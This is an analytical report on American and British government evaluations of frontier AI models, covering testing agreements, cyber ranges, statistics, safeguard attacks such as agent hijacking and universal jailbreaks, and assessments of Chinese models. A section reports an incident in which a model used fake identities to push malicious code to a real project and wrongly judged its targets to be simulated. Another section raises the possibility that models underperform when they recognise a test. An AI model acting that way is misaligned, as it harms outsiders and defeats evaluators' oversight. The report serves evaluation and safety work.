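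The change in who the results are for is clearer. In 2024 the announced purpose of sharing them was to help the companies improve their models. By 2026 NIST also wanted to give the rest of the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". Test results for American models help with the latter because they show how far ahead of Chinese models the American ones are. A developer that signed to have its safeguards tested is now also supplying data for a comparison between countries, though most American developers probably welcome the comparison because they expect it to favor them.

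### The TRAINS Taskforce

The other agencies take part through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group that the institute founded on 20 November 2024 and has chaired since. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first outside members came from four departments: Defense (its AI office and the National Security Agency), Energy (with ten national laboratories), Homeland Security (with its cybersecurity agency) and Health and Human Services (through the National Institutes of Health).

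Each member contributes experts, equipment, and money or other resources. The members jointly develop tests, assess national security risks, and run exercises in which they attack models. Their work covers subjects from nuclear and biological weapons to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, more than CAISI could cover with its own staff, which CNN put at roughly 30 people. CAISI contributes its relationship with the developers. A nuclear laboratory that wanted to test five companies' models would otherwise have to negotiate with each company.

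In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed the same departments in the taskforce as in 2024. Early in May, the day before it announced the new agreements, it updated its taskforce page to report participants from more than ten agencies. Either the taskforce grew in those five weeks or NIST had begun to count agencies within departments separately, so the claim that it expanded is somewhat uncertain.

The taskforce should interest developers more than any other part of the arrangement, because one of its stated goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space", meaning in their own work. The National Security Agency's work includes breaking into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. A finding that a model is good at discovering software flaws could therefore lead to stronger safeguards, or make an agency want the model for itself. No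 published term prevents an agency from using CAISI's results in this second way, though no public evidence shows that one has, and CAISI immediately reported the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI.

A defender of the taskforce could answer that the alternative, routing testing through the National Security Agency (NSA), would be worse. CNN reported that some officials wanted that arrangement, while others thought CAISI was the only agency with the right staff and expected the NSA's rules on sensitive information to complicate the work. With CAISI as chair, developers deal with a civilian laboratory, and the security agencies can still take part.

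NIST set up TRAINS to carry out the approach in Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which is no longer in force. The agencies can continue to meet without a presidential instruction, and the Action Plan still supports the work, but a department that wanted to withdraw its experts would now find it easier.

### More than 40 evaluations

In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 evaluations, a total that includes "other research" as well as tests before and after release. NIST did not break down the total or explain what counts as one evaluation.

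Some arithmetic helps to show what the number might mean. About 20 months passed between the first agreements and the announcement, so 40 evaluations would be two a month. For nearly all of that time CAISI had announced agreements with only two developers, which works out at one evaluation per company per month. Neither company released a major new model that often. The total must therefore include something else, and there are several candidates:

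- repeated tests of one model, or of successive versions of its safeguards, several of which Anthropic supplied
- separate tests of one model in different subjects, such as chemistry and hacking
- models from other developers, which may have cooperated before they signed or announced anything
- Chinese models, although NIST gave the total directly after describing its agreements with American developers

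The first two seem the most likely. They would also fit CAISI's size, since a staff of about 30 could hardly make a thorough new study of a frontier model every two weeks along with its other duties. CAISI has automated some evaluations, including those of general reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and can repeat them on a new model with fairly little labour.

NIST said that some of the evaluated models "remain unreleased", which shows that developers gave CAISI advanced models that the public could not yet use. NIST did not name these models, but Claude Mythos Preview could be one.

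### How much the instructions changed

The only reason NIST gave for renegotiating the agreements was that they had to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. There is no reason to doubt that officials reopened the agreements because of these instructions, but it is harder to show that the instructions caused most of the differences between the 2024 and 2026 agreements.

The influence of the new instructions is clearest in the purpose of the testing. The phrase "international AI competition" comes directly from the 2025 priorities, and nothing like it appeared in August 2024. The shift from safety to security also comes from those priorities. They are most likely also why the British institute is not mentioned, since an administration that wanted American leadership had little reason to advertise a foreign partner. Cooperation with the British continued despite the omission. Microsoft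 announced a British agreement together with its American one, and NIST had praised the joint work in September.

The 2025 instructions explain much less of the change in access. Anthropic's working arrangement for sharing unprotected models with testers had developed over a year of testing. TRAINS and the plan for classified tests both date from Biden's last months in office. NIST credited Lutnick with making CAISI the industry's primary point of contact for testing, but Locascio had listed almost the same role among the institute's tasks in October 2024. In these respects, the renegotiated agreements seem to have formalized what the government was already doing or planning.

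More capable models better explain why access deepened. When a model can give only textbook answers about hacking, testers learn most of what they need from the public version. Once it might break into a real network, they need to test it with its safeguards off, and they need specialists who know how real attacks work. Any administration would have had these needs, whatever its instructions said. NIST touched on the effect of improving models when it wrote that the agreements were flexible enough to respond to "continued AI advancements".

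The alarm over Mythos Preview in April 2026 may explain the timing of the new agreements. MeriTalk reported the agreements alongside officials' concerns about misuse, and Anthropic confirmed that it was discussing the model with the government. Axios noted that the announcement came one day after reports that the White House was considering government clearance of new models before release. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that, at about this time, Lutnick had also invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. Reuters was relaying a report by The Information, which relied on an unnamed Commerce Department official.

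But it would be surprising if CAISI had started and finished negotiations with three large companies in the roughly four weeks after the alarm began. NIST's slides of 27 March list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (the GSA is the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government). If this means three memoranda with AI developers, CAISI had already signed a third company before Mythos Preview became known. It could also mean three memoranda in total, in which case the line doesn't show how many developers had signed. The alarm probably sped up the agreements and made them more newsworthy, but had little effect on their basic terms.

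The companies' own interests are a good explanation for why they signed but a poor one for why the terms changed. Microsoft wrote that tests for national security risks depend on expertise found only in governments. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI to lead federal testing under a single national system, which would suit a company that otherwise has to follow several states' laws. But Altman was already arguing for national testing in August 2024. Because that preference stayed the same for two years, it explains little of what changed between the two announcements.

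The 2025 instructions seem to have determined the government's stated purpose for the tests and which results it most wants, while growing capabilities and a year of practical experience did more to determine what testers could see. The date of the renegotiation would help to check this. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to new terms in autumn 2025, that would suggest the instructions had more influence, while a date of April 2026 would suggest Mythos Preview did.

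In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters. The developers had agreed to share unreleased models and confidential results with a unit of NIST. Nobody has said publicly whether the agreements let those officials keep that access at the White House, or whether the companies would have to renegotiate again.

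## How a government evaluation is carried out

A testing agreement gives evaluators access to a model. Their findings depend on choices such as which version they receive, how long they let it work and what they compare it with, so two competent teams could test the same model and report quite different abilities.

A recent British test illustrates most of these choices. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). American tests follow similar steps.

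### Access and the choice of risk

Safeguards usually have two layers. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate filters called classifiers screen the conversation. Evaluators may need a version with one or both layers switched off.

SecureBio, a non-governmental group that tests models for biological risks, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one version had its biological classifiers switched off, another had neither layer of biological protection, and others had all safeguards on. All used the same underlying model, so differences in their answers came from the safeguards. AISI tested the model without its cyber safeguards.

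Access also depends on how much time the evaluator has with the model. AISI ran its test from 10 to 13 November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Four days were enough because AISI had already spent five months building the network.

Political instructions set the broad list of risks. AISI covers cyber, chemical and biological misuse, models' ability to act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. Evaluators then have to turn each risk into something they can observe. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examines whether a model can, by itself, find and use a way into a professionally reviewed network where nobody has planted one. Asking whether the model could help a hacker would be too vague, since a search engine can do that too. In August 2026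 NIST published a draft four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Question sets and simulated networks

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test because a computer can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in minutes and repeat the test on every new model. But like DualChem, they measure knowledge more than practical skill.

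Cyber evaluators test hacking skill more directly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Retrieving the flag proves that the attack worked, so scoring needs no judgement. Gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level challenges, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%.

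A cyber range is a whole simulated network in which the model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in sequence and recover when one fails. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended company with a route that the designers left open. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model later became the first to solve Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

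Zero Energy is a harder range that simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Nobody deliberately added a way to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 attempts that finished (an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth). GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

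The stated conditions limit what follows from this. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest list:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result does not describe the public product.
- The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.
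- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

The second and third conditions made the task easier. The fourth probably made it harder, because a human attacker can look things up and download tools. A small network makes the task harder by having fewer weak points, but easier by taking less time to search.

The setup error matters most because it started the models partway through getting into the network, which is a separate skill from moving around inside it. AISI described this starting point as assumed compromise, meaning the attacker already has a foothold. Real attackers often get one by tricking an employee, so the test is still realistic for the later stage of an attack. It is weaker evidence that the models could have got in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

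The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some news coverage compared this with the five months AISI took to build the range, but Thesis9 pointed out that building a test is a different task from passing it. A fair comparison would need skilled human attackers to attempt the same network.

### Studies of whether a model helps a novice

To measure uplift directly, researchers recruit people without relevant training and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use the model. Both groups attempt the same task, usually a harmless one that requires skills similar to those needed for the dangerous task. The uplift is the difference between their success rates.

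Such studies are slow and expensive, and small ones are usually inconclusive. Suppose 10 of 50 people (20%) succeed without the model and 18 of 50 (36%) succeed with it. The 95% margin of error on that 16-point difference is about 17 points, so the result is just compatible with the model making no difference. Showing that a model gives no dangerous uplift would take even more people. A study lasting weeks also cannot be completed in four days of pre-release access, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

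Agencies therefore rely on quicker substitutes for human studies before a release, and use human studies to check whether the substitutes are valid. NIST's draft guide of November 2026 is meant to make uplift studies more consistent.

### Attacking the safeguards

In a safeguard test, evaluators already know that the model can produce something harmful, and they try to make the protected version produce it. They mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any forbidden request. This is more serious than a method that unlocks a single answer, because a user can get help with every step of a harmful project.

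The British and American findings that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025 came from work of this type. OpenAI described joint tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, in which the British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a model's actions by placing instructions where the model will read them. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

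At Anthropic, government testers got harmful requests past the classifiers by disguising them, and one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards.

The ChatGPT Agent result is probably the best public argument for having government specialists do this work. Ordinary software testers had reason to dismiss the two flaws, and a team that tested only the model would not have looked for them, so the work required people who understood both software and AI models. But the companies chose to publish these successes, which are therefore weak evidence of how often such testing finds nothing.

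### Elicitation and the budget

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. A model may fail a task in a chat window that it could complete if it were able to run commands, read the output and try again. Evaluators call a model set up this way an agent, and the joint American and British team used agents to test o1 in 2024. Evaluators also adjust the instructions, supply tools, and decide how much computing time and how many attempts to allow.

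Attempts have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of independent attempts. It fails any one attempt with probability 0.8, fails ten in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and so succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at The Last Ones, according to gentic.news. When a model succeeds at roughly that rate, an agency will most likely report that it cannot do the task if it allows one attempt, and that it can if it allows ten.

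The calculation is valid only for independent attempts at a single task. A model that averages 20% on a set of tasks may always solve a fifth of them and never solve the rest, in which case extra attempts would not raise its score. Readers can tell whether this is the case only if evaluators publish results for each task.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who can practise on a private copy of a program needs only one success. On a guarded network, the first failure may alert the defenders, so the 20% is the more accurate figure for an attacker there.

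Time limits have the same effect. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Neither cost would deter a serious criminal. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes would have been failures, and the model would have looked far less capable than it was.

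Weak elicitation gives false reassurance and is hard to detect from outside. Thesis9 reported that AISI said GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time or different prompting. AISI also called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". A success proves that the model can do the task under the stated conditions, but a failure proves only that this team did not get it to. A developer that wants a lower score has no reason to correct a tester's poor technique, which is one argument for giving evaluators enough time and documentation to find the best set-up themselves.

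### Margins of error and comparisons

Suppose a model answers 32 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a fair sample of the subject, the standard error is

√(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.047,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points. The model's true score could reasonably lie anywhere from 23 to 41. On questions with four possible answers, pure guessing would score 25, so this result would not even show that the model knows the subject. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

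Results from cyber ranges have much wider margins of error because each attempt is long and agencies make few of them. The table gives each reported result with a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, calculated by the exact binomial method.

| Model | Range | Successes | Consistent true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
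| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three successes for GPT-5.5 instead of two, but the difference is too small to matter. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could also be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is better evidence that it had improved. The Zero Energy results are more reliable, because even the low end of the range means success in most attempts, and another model failed every attempt on the same network.

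Evaluators normally compare a model's scores with those of earlier models and sometimes human experts, and the joint tests of late 2024 used both comparisons. The American and British institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks on it and got past its safeguards in most cases. The institutes then tested o1, and their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development.

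In the American cyber test, o1 solved 18 of 40 capture-the-flag challenges (45%), while the best earlier model solved 14 (35%), according to NIST. With only 40 challenges, each percentage has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the scores alone cannot show that o1 was better. Because the models faced the same challenges, comparing them challenge by challenge is more precise. o1 solved every challenge that any earlier model had solved and some that none of them had, so it beat the best earlier model on four challenges and lost on none. If two equally able models differed on four challenges, one of them would win all four one time in eight, so this result is only weak evidence of improvement.

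To test skill at AI development, the American team asked models to make other machine-learning systems faster or more accurate. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best result people had achieved. o1 averaged 48%, about the same as the best earlier model's 49%.

These results were sensible and modest, and they have little bearing on current models. They are useful now as a record of method, because the institutes published the design, the comparisons and the limits of their work, including the short time they had. The public has less information about most of the 40-odd evaluations that CAISI reported in 2026.

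### Questions a model has already seen

All 40 of those cyber challenges were public. Solutions to such challenges circulate online, so o1 or competing models may have been trained on some of the answers. Evaluators can look for signs of this, for instance by rewording a question to see whether the score falls, but they can rarely prove that a model was not trained on the answer.

The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret, which NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) does for a wide range of subjects. Outside organisations supply a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the test and publishes a leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty for each score, according to its road map of 24 July (NIST, 2026). NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for government material that is sensitive but not classified. Data owners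 can have models tested on records they could never publish, which is an advantage over public benchmarks.

AITE launched with three tests and results from one model, and the evaluation period opened in August. The tests use image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. None concerns hacking or weapons, so the programme adds little to national security testing for now. Participation is voluntary. NIST expects to reach hundreds of tasks and datasets only over four phases, which have no fixed dates. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

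Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors, which is a serious drawback because faulty questions are common in AI testing. Using the questions risks exposing them, too. When a model runs on its developer's computers, every question passes through those computers, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep a copy. New simulated networks such as Zero Energy reduce this problem because they have no stock answer to memorise, but each takes months to build.

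### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caused a security incident. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the models open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* found that models had acted against real people or organisations 19 times, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had taken such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

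In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

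Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but some of the causes lay in the test itself. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The instructions did not forbid using the internet against outsiders, and no monitor watched the runs as they happened. The faulty prompt only partly explains the behavior, because the model also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed.

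The incident is also the best evidence on the more general problem that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though less often.

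Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat a model's attack as important evidence even if the developer argues that the model attacked only because it thought it was in a test. Their advice seems right, since the same model could mistake a customer's real network for a test and attack it.

Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the replays, but that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognized the test. If they recognized the test, the improvement may disappear in ordinary use. Tests of ability raise a similar doubt, because a model that detected the test could in principle perform below its best. On Zero Energy, this is hardly a concern for GPT-6 Astra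 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in every completed run, but it is harder to rule out for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt.

AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default, is adding live monitoring, and now checks that the intended solution works. These changes are sensible, but they make the test less like a real attack. AISI hopes to restore some realism with finer controls over what a model can reach online.

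### The report to the developer

A useful report gives the developer the scores, the exact test conditions, and enough detail to repeat any successful attack. Its timing matters as much as its content. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. The main finding was that an early version with its classifiers off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although the fully protected versions always refused. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

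SecureBio's early message made a repair possible. If SecureBio had waited for its final report, OpenAI would have had four days to change the model, and SecureBio would have had no time to test it again. OpenAI provided a corrected version before the launch, and that version refused every request in the same test. The correction could still be too specific to those requests, so a careful evaluator would also try new ones.

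## Testing Chinese open-weight models without an agreement

CAISI rarely has that kind of exchange with a Chinese developer, but it doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model. Evaluators run a downloaded copy on computers they control for as long as they like, and nobody can alter or withdraw it during testing.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran it on CAISI's own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. To rule out mistakes in the set-up, evaluators first reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. They also used Z.ai's instructions for mathematics questions, without which scores were 5–10% lower. Z.ai happened to publish those instructions, but a developer with a testing agreement could also have told the evaluators about any useful details it had not published.

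Without an agreement, CAISI usually gets an open-weight model no earlier than everyone else, so the model is already in public use by the time CAISI finds a flaw. CAISI can also learn little from the downloaded weights about the training data, and nothing about how the developer's own website handles users' information. But it has not promised these developers confidentiality and can publish scores they dislike. This may partly explain why NIST lists assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among CAISI's publications, but apparently no comparable assessment of an American model since Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025.

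### What each evaluation covered

Three evaluations show what CAISI can learn this way. They answer different questions, which news coverage often ran together.

| | DeepSeek, 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 May 2026 | Kimi K3, 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | V4 Pro | Kimi K3, with GLM-5.2 for comparison |
| American models | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | "The most cyber-capable" models |
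| Tests | 19 benchmarks | 9 benchmarks | ExploitBench and The Last Ones |
| Capability | Yes | Yes | Hacking only |
| Security weaknesses | Hijacking and jailbreaks | – | Whether safeguards blocked hacking |
| Political slant | Yes | – | – |
| Cost | Yes | Yes | – |

The AI Action Plan called for work on capability, security weaknesses and censorship. It did not call for price comparisons, although officials could treat them as part of "the state of international AI competition", which CAISI also had to assess. None of the three published summaries reports a search for backdoors, which Lutnick had specifically requested.

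### Capability

In September 2025 CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The individual scores are less one-sided. CAISI republished many of them in December in its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7% and DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 36.7%. But V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and on a test of graduate-level science. It also beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison, on six of the eight tests, and lost only on the two hacking tests. Lutnick's summary, "DeepSeek trailing far behind", is therefore a fair description of DeepSeek's hacking ability relative to the best closed models,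 but it would mislead a company that had already decided to run an open-weight model itself.

According to CAISI's evaluation (2026), V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The table gives CAISI's scores as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
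|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
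| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

To get from these scores to eight months, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts ability into points, scaled so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 14 times in 15. CAISI then plots ability against release date to estimate how much earlier American models reached the same level.

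V4 Pro's results were very uneven, which a single ability score does not show. It was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and close to it in science. Most of its deficit came from three benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The questions for PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests exactly, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only a subset of the challenges. A lag of eight months is a reasonable average over the subjects CAISI chose, but a buyer who wants help with mathematics would see hardly any lag.

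CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. Its use of private questions is also a strength, and probably part of the reason its results were lower than the company's.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published its parameters on 27 July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July, so they must have tested a hosted copy. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes the small selection of tests to the "specifics" of the hosting arrangement but does not identify the host. An ordinary paid account might have given them enough access. UK AISI planned to test the model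 again, on the same basis as other open-weight models, once the parameters were published.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives 32.2%, which agrees with the official figure, and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, so these scores are not the share of attacks that succeeded. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

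On The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given initial access. They noted that the exercise was easier than a real attack because it had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

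The institutes opened their summary with the finding that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the best models, but defenders may have more need to know what it can do in absolute terms. An attacker can download the model and keep trying, so even a one-in-ten success rate is very useful. A month before the summary, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had argued for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities as well as by how far behind they are.

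The comparison also overstates how much more the American models would help someone planning an attack. They ran without the outer safeguards that their public versions have. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### Security weaknesses and political slant

The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation is the only one of the three that tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent and turn it against its user. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

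Part of that difference may come from comparing downloaded models with hosted services. CAISI reported that in its GLM-5.2 tests it used the American models through their developers' services, with the usual filters on, and ran the Chinese models without adding any. It probably did the same in 2025. If so, the comparison is right for a business that runs the downloaded model without further protection, but it does not show how safe the model is on DeepSeek's own service or in a filtered version from an American cloud company. CAISI warned in the GLM-5.2 report that tests of a hosted version might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

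Not all Chinese models share the weakness, either. None of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, though it resisted tailored attacks for less time than American closed models did.

Testers can measure a model's political slant better by downloading its parameters than by using a website, which may add its own censorship. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's censorship appeared to be built into the model. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models repeated such narratives, and the rate can vary by language. In a later test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish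 or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these percentages cannot be compared directly with the 2025 scores.

Other testers have also found mixed results. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) tested Chinese and other models on hundreds of sensitive questions in several languages, and found that some Chinese models criticised their government quite freely. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". China Media Project, which tested DeepSeek's R1 both on its own computers and online, argued that testers should also look for subtler methods, such as emphasising some facts and drowning out others. Counting talking points would probably miss an accurate answer that left out the main event.

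### Cost

CAISI reported in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. CryptoRank objected that the comparison used the companies' hosted-service prices, whereas users can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. It also noted that DeepSeek had cut its official prices by more than half with newer models, which CAISI had not tested.

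That objection is strong. If V3.1 cost $100 for a given amount of work, GPT-5 mini cost $65. A DeepSeek model at half the old price would cost $50 if it used the same number of tokens (the small pieces of text developers charge for), making it cheaper than GPT-5 mini. CAISI's finding could therefore be correct for the models it tested but a poor guide for someone choosing a model that October.

The V4 Pro evaluation handled cost better. CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This was the toughest available competitor on price, yet V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI published the prices it used and explained why it had left out two benchmarks. However, it counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failed attempts. It also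 based the costs on DeepSeek's list prices, although it measured the model's ability on its own servers. A company that runs V4 Pro itself would have to work out its own costs.

### Information for buyers or trade policy

Much of the suspicion that these reports serve trade policy comes from how officials presented the first one. Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A commerce secretary has an obvious interest in selling American products, and CAISI answers to him. Congress has since used the centre's findings similarly. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited NIST's judgement that a Z.ai model had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model, and recommended building an American alternative.

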